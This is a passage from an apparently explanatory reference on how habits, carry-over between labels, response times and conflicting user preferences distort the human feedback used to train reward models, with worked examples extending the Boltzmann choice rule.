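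The researchers then controlled how long people had to prepare. Participants heard four evenly spaced tones and had to press a key on the fourth. The symbol appeared 0 to 1.2 seconds before that tone. With less than about 300 milliseconds to prepare, people guessed. With 300 to 600 milliseconds, they often pressed the key that had been correct during practice. When they had slightly more than the minimum time needed to respond accurately, they pressed this old key 25 percentage points more often after four days of practice than after minimal practice. With more time, they usually pressed the new key instead.

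In this explanation, seeing the symbol automatically prepares the old response, and a slower goal-directed process replaces it if there is time. A model with both steps fit the data from 17 of the 22 participants better than a model without the habit. Another 14 people practised for 20 days and made more of these errors under time pressure, apparently because they prepared the old response faster. The habit did not seem harder to override.

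Collingwood later refitted the same data and found that models in which habits are learned from repetition described most participants better than models in which they are learned from reward. However, the two kinds of learning are hard to tell apart in these data because people mostly pressed the correct key during practice.

Time pressure exposes old responses better in some tests than in others. In *Does time pressure reveal habits?*, Rafei, Suddell and colleagues (2026) gave two groups of nearly 30 people the same 1,440 trials of training over six days. One group then had to switch to a different response for some of the pictures. With the least time to prepare, they were right on 64% of the changed pictures and 89% of the unchanged ones, and they gave the old responses much less often when they had more time. The other group had to stop responding to pictures whose outcome had lost its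 value. They held back about 83% of the time even with the least time to prepare, and more time did not help.

An annotator's task is closer to switching than to stopping, because a comparison usually requires a choice between two answers. But reading those answers takes many seconds, which is more than enough time to override a response prepared in half a second. The experiments therefore suggest that this kind of slip matters mainly when annotators choose before reading the answers.

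The various tests of habit may not measure the same thing. *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab* (Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues, 2024) reports results from 220 people who did six habit tasks, including versions of devaluation, contingency degradation and the two-step task. The four older tasks each reproduced their published effects, but people who looked habitual in one did not look habitual in the others. Measures based on choices were almost uncorrelated, and the highest correlation between response-time measures was 0.20. Unreliable individual scores could explain some of this, but a single strong habit trait should still have been visible. So there is little reason to expect a laboratory score to predict which annotators will label out of habit.

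One of Nebe and colleagues' new tasks is particularly relevant to raters because it varied how often people chose an option separately from how much reward it gave. In a final test without rewards, both affected people's choices. A one-standard-deviation increase in the difference in value multiplied the odds of choosing an option by nearly ten, while the same increase in the difference in past choices multiplied them by 1.25. In another task, which never gave rewards, options that people had often chosen on instruction also became slightly more popular, although that evidence was weaker (p = 0.039).

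Past choices did not affect people's later ratings of the options in either task. If this also holds for chatbot answers, habit might interfere less with ratings than with comparisons as a measure of what a rater values. The researchers had expected repetition to raise ratings, so the finding deserves a direct test before anyone relies on it.

Their attempt to fit models to the choices was less conclusive. In the comparison they had registered in advance, value learning alone fit best, and only 18 of 213 people were better described by adding a record of past choices. The researchers then tried a version in which more weight on past choices automatically meant less weight on value, and it fit best for 211 people. Because they added this version after seeing the first result, its success is a reason for further study rather than a confirmation. It also shows that a small decision about the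 form of the model can greatly change how important habit appears to be.

### Models found by AI

Researchers usually choose between a few models they wrote themselves. In *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning*, Kasenberg, Castro and colleagues (2026) used AI to search a much wider range of models. Their system, DataDIVER, has a language model write and repeatedly edit short computer programs that predict a person's or animal's next choice. It first keeps the programs that predict best, however complicated they are, and then simplifies them while limiting the loss of accuracy.

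The researchers applied it to five datasets from people, monkeys, rats and flies. Overall, the most accurate programs predicted choices about as well as neural networks, though slightly less well in the human data. Of the 58 programs they tested, 54 did significantly better than the best models experts had written by hand, and the simplest were also less complex than those models.

In the human dataset, people chose repeatedly among four options that paid between 1 and 100 points. The programs appeared to update the value of the chosen option gradually, as the delta rule does, but the researchers could replace this with a simpler rule in which the latest reward overwrites the old value. An option that paid 80 points and then 40 is then worth 40. The values of the other options drift towards the average of recent rewards. This resembles working memory more than model-free learning, which agrees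 with what Collins found on a different task.

The rule also makes the unusual prediction that a high reward on the last trial encourages a person to repeat their choice, while high rewards on earlier trials encourage them to switch. The earlier rewards have raised the values of the alternatives but have no lasting effect on the value of the chosen option. The researchers went back to the data and found this pattern.

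The programs differ from Miller and colleagues' model in how habits fade. In two of them, the tendency to repeat an option falls to zero after the person chooses something else once. Under Miller and colleagues' rule with a rate of 0.1, one such choice would reduce a strength of 0.65 only to 0.59. The data again supported the programs. After an interruption, people were less likely to return to an option they had chosen many times in a row, whereas a habit that changed gradually would have made them more likely to return.

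This is a reason not to assume that all repetition builds up and fades at one slow rate, but it does not refute slow habits in general. The payouts in the game kept changing, as they do in the two-step task, and such conditions discourage lasting habits. Only two of the programs included the reset, and Kasenberg and colleagues treat the programs as hypotheses that need testing in new experiments.

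### A rater who repeats

These findings suggest a simple extension of the Boltzmann rule. The version below is original to this reference. It assumes that a rater compares pairs in which one answer is longer, and that the habit attaches to length:

log-odds of choosing the longer answer = beta × (r_long − r_short) + κ × (H_long − H_short)

The first part is the usual reward term. H_long and H_short are habit strengths that follow Miller and colleagues' rule, and κ (kappa) sets their weight. If the strengths change slowly, H_long minus H_short settles close to the share of the time the rater has been choosing the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one. The rater's past choices therefore influence later ones, and we can work out where the choices end up.

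| Weight on habit, κ | Slight preference for length (reward term 0.5) | No preference (reward term 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62% longer | 50% longer |
| 1 | 72% longer | 50% longer |
| 3 | 96% longer | 93% or 7% longer |

At κ = 1, habit exaggerates an existing preference. A developer who fitted the ordinary Boltzmann rule to this rater's labels would estimate the reward term at 0.94 instead of 0.5. At κ = 3, even a rater with no preference ends up choosing one kind of answer 93% of the time, and which kind is a matter of chance. This happens only when κ is above 2, where an accidental lean towards longer answers, for example, keeps growing. Below that value, the lean fades.

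Nebe and colleagues' results suggest that κ is small when people have clear preferences and enough time, so the cases in the lower rows of the table may be rare. But even a weak habit could matter in close comparisons, because the rater has little other reason to choose either option.

A developer is more likely to detect this problem than the flattery bias, because the labels include the rater's earlier choices. But detection is hard when a rater always picks the longer answer, because the habit strengths then stay near 1 and 0. The habit adds the same amount to every comparison, just as a real taste for length would.

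The developer could break up the sequence. Suppose one rater has a reward term of 0.5 and a κ of 1, and another has a reward term of 1.5 and no habit. After a long run of longer answers, both choose the longer answer 82% of the time when the pair is otherwise equal. The developer then inserts ten pairs in which the shorter answer is obviously better, and both raters choose it each time. With a habit rate of 0.1, the first rater's chance of choosing the longer answer on the next otherwise equal pair falls to 55%, while the second rater's stays at 82%. If habits reset as quickly as Kasenberg and colleagues' programs suggest, fewer interruptions would be enough. The developer would have to tell raters that the rubric has not changed, because a careful rater who thought it had would also shift towards shorter answers.

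The calculation also depends on knowing what the habit attaches to. Collins's participants saw each picture at least ten times and formed a separate habit for each, but an annotator rarely sees the same pair of answers twice. The annotator's habit might instead attach to length, a confident tone, or the button on the left. Randomising which side each answer appears on keeps a left-button habit from favouring any kind of answer, but it doesn't help with a habit of picking the longer answer, because the annotator can do that whichever side it is on.

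## Annotators who repeat labels without deliberating

Laboratory studies of habit use pedals, snacks and unfamiliar symbols. A few research groups have examined records of real labelling work to see whether annotators also repeat themselves. None of them studied comparisons of chatbot answers, so their results apply to preference learning only by analogy.

### Longer runs in a Setswana dataset

*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) describes three students who labelled 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a southern African language. All three were native speakers, and they marked each tweet as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate. After a training round of 65 tweets, they labelled seven batches of 500 at their own pace, while the software recorded the time of every label.

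Agreement between annotators fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what random labelling would produce. With five labels to choose from, this means two annotators gave the same label to about 94% of tweets in the first batch and 68% in the last.

Over the same period, the annotators repeated their previous label more often, which the researchers call autopilot. The mean run of identical labels grew from about 1.4–1.5 labels in training to 1.7–1.9 by the last two batches, most clearly for two of the three annotators. This means the share of labels that repeated the previous one rose from about 30% to about 45%.

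But chance also produces runs. In the finished dataset, about 15% of tweets were positive, 42% negative and 43% neutral. An annotator who saw tweets in random order and used the labels at those rates, regardless of the previous label, would have a mean run length of 1.6. The late runs are only slightly longer than that, and the early ones are shorter. An annotator who simply started using one label more often would also produce longer runs. With 60% neutral, 30% negative and 10% positive, the mean would be 1.85. So the longer runs could come from repeating labels without deliberating, or from a changed opinion about the boundary between neutral and negative, which was the most common source of disagreement between the annotators.

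Labeling speed had no clear link with agreement, although annotators who label without deliberating should presumably be fast. The median time between labels fell from about 20 seconds to under 9, but the largest drop came between the first two batches, when agreement stayed high. The annotators also spent about as long on tweets they disagreed about as on those they agreed about.

The best predictor of agreement was how close together in time the three annotators labelled a tweet. Agreement was 0.98 when all three labelled it within a minute, and 0.65 when the first and last labels were more than a day apart. The later batches coincided with tests and the end of the semester, and the students spread their work over more days, so scheduling could also explain the decline.

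The figure of 0.98 is a little suspicious. All three annotators reached the same tweet within the same minute 901 times, so they may have been working side by side. The software hid their labels from each other, but they could still have talked. If they did, part of the later decline came from no longer working together, and the scores may overstate how much their care changed.

Three annotators from one university can't show how common it is for annotators to repeat labels without deliberating. Agreement between annotators is also a poor measure of habit in general, because it would have risen if all three had begun answering "neutral" out of habit.

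### Carry-over and drift in other labelling work

A more direct test is to check whether an annotator's last label predicts the next one, after controlling for the correct answer. *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2017) applies this test to several sets of labels from online workers. In two of these sets, workers chose between two answers. In one, they judged whether one sentence followed from another, and in the other, which of two events happened first.

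Among workers who used both answers, giving an answer made the same answer less likely next time, the opposite of what a habit would do. It multiplied the odds of a repeat by about 0.6 in the event task and about 0.83 in the sentence task. The workers may have expected the two answers to alternate, like gamblers who think red is due after a run of black.

The result depends on which workers are included. Mathur and colleagues had excluded workers who gave the same answer throughout, but those workers are the most obvious candidates for repeating labels without deliberating. When all workers were included, the effect in the event task was positive, and the effect was not statistically significant in either task.

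When workers rated translations on a 100-point scale, the carry-over went in the other direction, toward the previous score. A translation scored 0.18 standard deviations lower after a poorly rated one than after a highly rated one. Among the most reliable workers, the carry-over was weak and shrank by about two-thirds between the first and last thirds of a 100-item set. A habit that grows with repetition should have made it stronger, so these workers were probably still getting used to the scale. Among workers who failed the quality checks, the carry-over was several times stronger and didn't shrink, possibly because they relied on their last score instead of reading the translation.

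An item's score depends on its position in the sequence as well as on the item before it. In an experiment in *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation* (2022), 240 workers scored the same five items, with two workers for each possible order. The best item scored higher when it came late, and the two worst scored lower when they came late, apparently because workers avoid extreme scores until they have seen what else there is.

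Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2024), in *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*, found a steadier drift. They asked 908 people to label tweets in batches of 50. The fiftieth tweet in a batch was 2.8 percentage points less likely than the first to be labeled "hate speech", and 4.5 points less likely to be labeled "offensive". Fatigue or boredom might explain this, but every annotator of a batch saw its tweets in the same order, so the cause is hard to establish. A rater who slowly becomes less willing to flag anything will produce longer runs of "not offensive", even if no label influences the next.

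*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), a larger experiment, found no lasting effect of the first few items. In it, 2,784 people checked figures that an AI system had supposedly extracted from company reports. The first three figures were all correct for some participants and all wrong for the others, so a careful participant would begin with three identical verdicts. The two groups' verdicts on the next seven figures did not differ meaningfully, but three repetitions may be too few to start a habit.

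In the same experiment, participants flagged fewer errors when they had to type in the right value for each one. This suggests that a long run of "correct" labels can also come from people avoiding effort, in which case it would disappear if flagging an error took no extra effort.

Stress could cause a slower kind of drift. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that sustained distressing work changes what raters reward, perhaps leading them to favour answers that offer emotional validation early. A reward model would then learn an average over the raters' states. Collecting more labels wouldn't remove the shift if many raters worked under the same conditions, and checking agreement between raters could miss it for the same reason. They offer a plan for auditing models but have not yet shown that the effect exists. They note that most public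 evidence of strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling, with much less from preference ranking.

### Adding the last choice to the Boltzmann rule

Since carry-over can go either way, a rater model should let the data decide its sign. The smallest extension of the Boltzmann rule that does so is

log-odds of choosing the longer answer = beta × (r_long − r_short) + κ × previous choice

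where the previous choice is +1 if the rater last picked the longer answer and −1 if they picked the shorter one. A positive κ makes the rater repeat themselves, a negative κ makes them alternate, and at zero the ordinary rule returns. It is the habit model of the previous section with a learning rate of 1.

This equation is not new, although applying it to comparisons of chatbot answers is original to this reference. Mathur and colleagues' regression has almost the same form. *A Bayesian Approach for Sequence Tagging with Crowds* (2018) also lets each label depend on the annotator's previous one, but its annotators tag the words of a text, where the correct labels of neighbouring words are often related.

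Suppose the longer answer is better, the reward term is 1 and κ is 0.5. If the rater chose the longer answer last time, the log-odds of choosing it now are 1.5, and they pick it 82% of the time. If they chose the shorter answer last time, the log-odds are 0.5, and they pick the longer one 62% of the time. Without carry-over, the figure would be 73%.

A developer who fits the ordinary Boltzmann rule ignores the previous choice and pools all the labels. The resulting estimate depends on the order in which the pairs appeared.

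| Order of the comparisons | Chance of choosing the better answer | Estimated reward term (true value 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Random, with the longer answer better in half the pairs | 72% | 0.94 |
| A long block in which the longer answer is always better | 77% | 1.23 |
| Like pairs grouped so that the previous choice always matches | 82% | 1.50 |

In random order, the carry-over favours the better answer as often as the worse one, so the effects nearly cancel. The estimate is slightly low because a downward push of 0.5 subtracts 11 percentage points, while an upward push of the same size adds only 9. In a block of similar pairs, the carry-over mostly favours the better answer, though the rater's slips interrupt it. The last row shows the limiting case without slips. A developer might approach it by putting an easy pair of the same kind before every hard one.

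If κ is negative, grouping has the reverse effect. Mathur and colleagues coded the previous answer as 0 or 1, so their coefficients are twice as large as κ would be. Halving the coefficient from their event task gives a κ of about −0.26. With that κ, a long block would give an estimate of 0.88 for a reward term of 1.

Random order therefore removes most of this bias without the developer having to estimate κ. Mathur and colleagues recommend a separate random order for each worker, because with a shared order the carry-over pushes the same items in the same direction for everyone. In the translation data, items that followed a bad translation and items that followed a good one differed by 0.18 standard deviations, and averaging the scores of 15 workers reduced this gap only to 0.12.

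### A lasting leaning and a carry-over both produce runs

Random order keeps repetition from biasing the average, but a developer still can't tell which raters are repeating themselves. A rater who picks the longer answer eight times in a row might be influenced by each previous choice, or might just consistently prefer long answers.

Economists have the same problem with shoppers. A household may buy the same brand every week because it likes that brand better, or because buying it once makes buying it again easier. Economists call the second effect state dependence, since the past choice itself changes the next one. They call lasting differences between people, such as a preference for one brand, heterogeneity. *Sufficient Statistics for Markovian Feedback Processes and Unobserved Heterogeneity* (2025) describes the patterns over time that come from state dependence as true dynamics, and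 those that come from heterogeneity as spurious. *Identification of Average Marginal Effects in Fixed Effects Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2021) uses purchase records to estimate how much of consumers' brand loyalty comes from each.

A hypothetical group of raters shows how easily a stable preference can be mistaken for a tendency to repeat the last choice. Half the raters pick the longer answer 80% of the time, and the other half pick it 20% of the time. No rater's last choice affects the next. A developer who has the labels in order but not the raters' names would find that after a longer answer, the next choice is longer 68% of the time, because most of the longer choices came from raters who like length. After a shorter answer, the next choice is longer only 32% of the time. Fitting the equation above with no reward difference would give a κ of 0.75, although the true value is zero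 for every rater.

The usual remedy is to give each person a leaning of their own. *Identification in Some Discrete Choice Models* (2023) sets out a model of this kind, with one term for the last choice and another for each person's lasting taste, and traces the motive for it to work that Heckman published in 1978 and 1981. For a rater the equation becomes

log-odds of choosing the longer answer = leaning + κ × previous choice

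where the leaning includes the reward term and anything else that stays constant for that rater.

Each rater's leaning is hard to estimate well from a short record. Economists sometimes avoid the problem by comparing sequences in which the leaning cancels out. For example, a rater might make four choices in a row, each marked L for longer or S for shorter. The sequences LLSS and LSLS each contain two Ls and two Ss, and both start with L and end with S, so a leaning towards length alone would make them equally likely. But LLSS contains two repeats and one switch, while LSLS contains three switches. LLSS is therefore exp(2κ) times as likely as LSLS, whatever the rater's leaning.

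At κ = 0.5, LLSS should occur 2.7 times as often as LSLS. In the invented group without carry-over, the two sequences are equally common, even when the developer pools all the raters. The developer still has to know that the four choices came from one person and in what order.

The comparison also requires each rater to see the pairs in random order. If the pairs differ, a batch in which the long answers are better at first and the short answers are better later will produce LLSS without any carry-over. Random order makes every arrangement of the pairs equally likely, so an excess of LLSS points to something in the rater. With differing pairs, the ratio no longer equals exp(2κ) exactly, but it is still 1 when κ is zero and the rater's leaning is steady.

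A preference that drifts is harder to rule out. Someone who grows tired of long answers halfway through will also choose LLSS more often than LSLS. Beck and colleagues' 2024 study found a drift of under five percentage points over 50 tweets, which would hardly matter over four choices. But the Setswana annotators sometimes went days between sessions, and a change of mind in that time could matter more.

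Habits may also depend on more than the last choice. *Sufficient Statistics for Unobserved Heterogeneity in Structural Dynamic Logit Models* (2018) includes a second kind of state dependence, in which choices depend on how long ago the person last switched. A rater whose habit builds slowly would become less likely to switch the longer they repeated a label, and the one-step model would not capture this.

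### Records that would separate the explanations

A developer who designs the labelling job, rather than receiving a finished dataset, can test for repetition most directly by showing a rater the same pair twice without telling them. The first time, the pair follows one whose longer answer is obviously better, and the second time it follows one whose shorter answer is. The reward difference and the rater's lasting leaning are the same both times, so a consistent change in the rater's choices must come from what went before. The rater in the worked example would choose the longer answer 82% of the time in the first position and 62% in the second. Detecting that difference reliably in one rater takes about 80 comparisons in each position, but a developer could combine many raters, since each serves as their own control.

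Swapping the sides on which the answers appear can reveal a different habit. A rater who judges the content picks the same answer after the swap, while a rater who keeps pressing the left button picks the other one. The table shows what each kind of rater would do if nothing else affected their choice.

| Rater | Same pair after a longer and after a shorter choice | Same pair with sides swapped | Same pair weeks later |
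|---|---|---|---|
| Leans towards longer answers | No change | Same answer | No change |
| Repeats the last kind of answer | Chooses longer more often after a longer choice | Same answer | No change on average |
| Always presses the left button | No change | The other answer | No change if sides stay the same |
| Drifts over time | No change | Same answer | Changes |

These are averages, because a rater with a low beta will sometimes change their answer at random. The order of the two presentations should also vary between pairs, or drift could be mistaken for carry-over.

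Hidden repeats are a practical way to check whether annotators label consistently. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026), two researchers judged 1,000 uses of "rather than" in scientific papers as annoying or legitimate. In each batch, 40 early items reappeared later under new identifiers. One researcher gave the same label to 76% of the repeats and the other to 84%. The first also reported becoming more sensitive to the phrase as the work went on. Because the items came in random order, such drift would affect every group of papers about equally, so it would distort the overall share of annoying uses more than a comparison between groups.

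These repeats measured consistency over time, but they couldn't measure carry-over because the researchers didn't control which item came before each repeat. High consistency also doesn't rule out habit.

A rater who recognises a pair may also repeat the earlier answer from memory. In Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts (2025), *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset*, two annotators re-rated 250 texts after four months. They recognised some of the texts but didn't remember their ratings. The correlation between first and second ratings was 0.58 for one annotator and 0.42 for the other. These figures are probably lower than for ordinary texts, because the researchers had picked most of the 250 for their unusually large disagreements. One annotator suspected that, after several subjective texts in a row, they had started looking for signs of objectivity and rated the next text as more objective.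 That would correspond to a negative κ, as in Mathur and colleagues' two-answer tasks.

Outside researchers rarely have the records these tests need. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk report that preference datasets often include timestamps, but do not reliably identify raters and usually leave out what each rater had seen before. Without rater identities, even the sequence comparison is impossible. Statistical methods can't fully make up for the missing information. Raheja and Pochhi cite a result that pairwise labels alone cannot identify hidden types of annotators, and that a developer would need rankings of at least three answers. A company that collects its own labels could easily store a rater code, a time, the position of each answer and the previous item.

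### What response times add

Timestamps also give a rough measure of how long each choice took. People usually decide faster when one option is clearly better, so response times might show how strongly annotators prefer the option they chose.

Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, build on the drift-diffusion model, which treats a decision as a running total of noisy evidence. The total starts at zero and drifts towards the better option at a speed equal to the reward difference, r. The rater responds when it reaches a barrier at +a for one option or −a for the other. A cautious rater has distant barriers and a hasty one has close barriers. The model gives a formula for choices and another for times:

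P(better option) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2 × a × r))

mean decision time = a × tanh(a × r) / r

The first is the Boltzmann rule with a beta of 2a. In the second, tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. If a is 1 and each choice counts as +1 or −1, dividing the mean choice by the mean time gives the reward difference exactly.

Decision times help most when raters almost always choose the same answer. With a at 1, a rater facing a reward difference of 2 picks the better answer 98.2% of the time, and with a difference of 3, 99.8% of the time. Telling those rates apart would take many labels. The mean decision times differ much more, at 0.48 and 0.33 in the model's units. For linear reward functions, Sawarni and colleagues prove that the error from choices alone grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, and that adding decision times makes it grow far more slowly. Their experiments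 on synthetic and partly synthetic data support this.

Response times could also help distinguish raters who care more from raters who choose more carefully, a difference the Boltzmann rule leaves ambiguous. A rater with a barrier of 1 and a reward difference of 0.5 picks the better answer 73% of the time, as does a rater with a barrier of 0.5 and a reward difference of 1, but the first takes four times as long on average. This comparison works only if both raters' evidence is equally noisy. That assumption can't be confirmed from choices and response times, because scaling up one rater's noise, barriers and reward differences together would change neither.

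In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) assume less about how response times arise. Some people read faster than others, so their method ranks comparisons by speed within each annotator and trains the reward model to give larger reward differences to the quicker ones. In simulations, it matched the accuracy of the ordinary Bradley–Terry fit using 61–83% of the data. This advantage vanished when the researchers shuffled the response times, so it came from the information in them. But those times were simulated too, and in their language-model experiments the researchers instead measured preference strength by agreement between annotators.

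Neither method has a term for habit, and a habitual choice can be quick. The following calculation is original to this reference. Suppose that a rater has no preference between two answers, but chose the longer answer last time, which moves the starting point of the evidence 60% of the way towards the barrier for "longer". They will pick the longer answer 80% of the time, and their mean decision time will fall from 1 to 0.64. A developer who uses only the choices would estimate a reward difference of 0.69, when the true value is zero. Dividing the mean choice by the mean time gives 0.94, so including response times makes the error larger, because the model interprets fast habitual choices as strong preferences. In random order, such errors would largely cancel across pairs, but a method that gives fast choices more weight would still overweight the habitual ones.

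The same model suggests how response times could reveal carry-over. When evidence starts midway between the barriers, a rater takes equally long on average to reach either one, however large the reward difference. When the starting point has shifted toward the previous choice, repeats are faster than switches. In the example, choosing the longer answer again takes 0.48 on average, while switching to the shorter one takes 1.28. A developer could therefore compare how long each rater takes to repeat and to switch on similar pairs. In real decisions, however, attention varies from one comparison to the next, which can also make one kind of choice slower.

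Overall speed is a much less promising sign. It did not predict agreement among the Setswana annotators. In Beck and colleagues' 2025 experiment, time spent on the task was almost uncorrelated with accuracy, although slower participants were somewhat more accurate once the researchers controlled for other differences between them.

Reading time is the main practical obstacle. Sawarni and colleagues assume that a developer can subtract the time a rater needs to take in the options. That may be reasonable for images, but the time needed to read text depends on its length and difficulty. If a comparison takes two minutes to read, a half-second change in decision time would be nearly impossible to detect. A cruder check for labels given too quickly is more realistic. Most people would need more than two minutes to read two 300-word answers, so a rater who chooses after ten seconds can't have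 read both in full. The developer could set such labels aside or give them less weight, without knowing whether the rater acted from habit, skimmed, or was in a hurry.

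## Engagement data from users with conflicting preferences

Paid annotators know that their answers will train a system. People who watch videos or talk to a chatbot are mostly using the product, but companies also treat their clicks and viewing time as evidence of what they like. This feedback is plentiful and cheap to collect, but it is hard to interpret because a user who stays for an hour may have enjoyed it or failed to stop.

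Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, model a platform that tries to make its users happy but fails because it assumes that people do what they want to do. They compare the platform to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips after seeing a guest empty it. The guest may love chips, or may be hoping that the host will take the bowl away.

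### Two systems, one session length

In the model, a user goes through items such as videos one at a time, and two systems share control. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the current item. System 2 looks ahead and weighs staying against other uses of the time. Kleinberg and colleagues treat system 2's preferences as what the user really wants. The model has four parameters:

- v is the average value of an item to system 2 while the user is still interested.
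- W is what the user would gain by spending the same time elsewhere.
- q, the "span", is the probability after each item that system 2 wants more. Once interest ends, further items have no value.
- p, the "moreishness", is the probability that an item makes system 1 go straight on to the next one, whatever system 2 wants.

A session has two phases. While the user is interested, each item brings a net gain of v − W, and this phase lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average. After that the user wants to leave, but can do so only when an item fails to trigger system 1. This second phase lasts p/(1 − p) items on average, and each one costs W. So

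average session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

average net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p)

A user who expects a negative net value doesn't visit at all.

In an invented example with two kinds of content, an item of either kind is worth 2 to an interested user, and the time spent on it is worth 1.

| | Tutorials | Celebrity clips |
|---|---|---|
| Span, q | 0.875 | 0.5 |
| Moreishness, p | 0.5 | 0.875 |
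| Items the user wanted | 8 | 2 |
| Items after interest ended | 1 | 7 |
| Average session length | 9 | 9 |
| Average net value | +7 | −5 |

Swapping p and q doesn't change the average session length or the probability of any particular length, so a platform that records only session lengths can't tell the tutorials from the clips, however many sessions it observes.

Kleinberg and colleagues assume that users foresee how hard it will be to stop, and such a user would avoid the clips. The example drops only this assumption. The clips user in the table expects to leave once interest fades, and so expects a gain of 2.

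The problem remains even when the user has foresight. Suppose the platform makes the tutorials steadily more moreish and changes nothing else. At p = 0, the average session is 8 items long and worth 8 to the user. At p = 0.8 it is 12 items long and worth 4, and at p = 0.89 it is 16 items long and worth nothing. Beyond that point, the user quits. Engagement would double and then suddenly drop to zero, and the most engaging version would give the user no benefit.

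Moreishness is not always bad, because content that is hard to put down may also be better. If v in this example rose by half of p, the user would do best at p = 0.5, where a session is worth 9. A platform that maximised session length would raise p to about 0.92, where a session is again worth zero. Engagement can also mislead even when system 1 plays no part. A long series of instructional videos may hold people longer than a single short one that would have served them better.

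### Observations that would tell them apart

The platform could ask users how satisfied they were after each session and compare the answers with session length. In the example, a 20-item session of tutorials has an average net value of about +17, and a 20-item session of clips has one of about −15. The platform could also ask how long users had meant to stay. Tutorial users would report about one unwanted item per session, and clip users about seven.

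Some behaviour is informative too, if the platform looks beyond the length of a visit. When sessions grow longer but fewer people come, the content has probably become more moreish. A suggested break gives system 2 a chance to regain control, so many users leaving right after one also suggests moreish content. In the example, the user has already lost interest at 11% of the tutorial items and 78% of the clips. Autoplay should have the opposite effect to a break, so the content that gains most from it is probably the most moreish. All of these inferences depend on an assumption about how a break or autoplay affects the user, which Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge can't come from the data alone.

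The researchers conclude that platforms can still use engagement data. Surveys are too scarce to guide every recommendation, but they can show for which content engagement tracks value, and for that content the platform can rely on its plentiful behavioural data. Nor do the researchers conclude that platforms should remove everything moreish. Minimising regretted time would be a poor goal, since users who never visit have nothing to regret. They also argue that designers must consider the content when choosing an interface, because a break that helps with clips does little for tutorials. Recommending more options gives system 2 a better choice but also creates more chances for a thumbnail to trigger system 1, so a platform that maximises engagement will often, though not always, offer too many.

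The model leaves out habit. Its users are the same on every visit, whereas in Becker and Murphy's theory of addiction past use changes later demand.

### Steering an algorithm by refusing

Users who notice that a platform learns from them can also change their behaviour to influence it. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) analyses what this requires. In its model, system 2 decides whether to accept each recommendation, and system 1 determines how long the user then stays. The algorithm recommends whatever it expects to produce the most engagement.

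One of Shirali's examples is a person who wants calm music while working but also likes a singer whose songs are distracting. Suppose, with invented numbers, that this person listens to 10 songs in a row when they accept the singer and 4 when they accept calm music. If they accept both every time, the algorithm gets more listening by offering the singer. For calm music to get more listening on average, they must accept the singer less than 40% of the time while still accepting calm music every time.

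Refusing has a cost, because the singer's music is still worth something to them. Suppose accepting it is worth 4 and accepting calm music is worth 5. In the hardest case, so many other users like the singer that the algorithm offers the singer by default, and this user has to refuse outright to stand out. The refusal costs 4 now and gains 1 on each later recommendation. Shirali shows that it pays only if

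horizon > value of calm music / (value of calm music − value of the singer)

where the horizon measures how many recommendations ahead the user effectively looks, counting the current one. In this example it must exceed 5. If the singer were worth 4.5, it would have to exceed 10. Users who look less far ahead accept the singer every time, and the algorithm goes on serving its own objective.

A button that signals disinterest lowers this burden if pressing it takes a little effort. With an effort penalty of 0.1 per press, the required horizon falls from 5 to 3.5. The user can press the button whenever the singer comes up and still accept the singer almost 40% of the time, so they no longer have to give up all of the singer's music to show their preference.

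These results come from a simplified game in which users know what each item is worth to them and the algorithm knows how users behave. If real users do steer in this way, they may skip items they would have enjoyed, as the listener in the example does, and a developer who read the skips as dislike would underrate those items. Shirali suggests that the same conflict can arise with chatbots, for example when an engineer wants a quick answer from a service that charges per call.

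### Field experiments on unwanted use

*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2022) is the best-known field test of whether people use social media more than they want to. The researchers recruited about 2,000 American adults in 2020 and installed an app that recorded phone use. The study covered Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which together took up 153 minutes of the average participant's day.

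Allcott and colleagues offered randomly chosen participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their app use over three weeks. This group cut back by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. They still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group in the next three weeks, when they were no longer paid, and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that. Past use therefore affects later use, but this alone doesn't make the use unwanted. The researchers note that learning or investment in online friendships could produce the same persistence.

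Some participants, chosen by a separate random draw, got a tool for setting daily time limits on each app. Changes took effect the next day, so they couldn't raise a limit in a weak moment. Nobody paid them to use the tool, but at the end 78% had limits in place that would have cut into their earlier use. Their use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, although about 12 of those minutes moved to other phone apps. On average, they would have given up $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks. Such commitment choices are better evidence of conflicting preferences than complaints about screen time.

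The study's most quoted result is that self-control problems cause 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day. This estimate, which the researchers consider conservative, comes from an economic model in which each extra minute of use today increases use tomorrow. The model also predicts that the effect of the limits should have grown as old habits faded, but the measured effect shrank slightly. The 16% reduction is more direct evidence, though it might be smaller in other settings, because the surveys guided participants through setting limits that matched their stated ideal.

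Later studies used smaller interventions. In the Danish Competition and Consumer Authority's *Disrupting Social Media Habits* (2025), 269 teenagers used their phones normally for two weeks and then had one of three prompts for four weeks. Those who had to wait six seconds before a social media app opened spent 36% less time on social media than before, and those who had to enter how long they planned to stay spent 31% less. A third group, asked for their reasons every fifth time they opened an app, barely changed their use, so the time of year probably doesn't explain the reductions. *Before You Scroll Again* (2026) describes a similar experiment with 280 people, in which a short wait and an option to cancel reduced app openings by 57% over six weeks.

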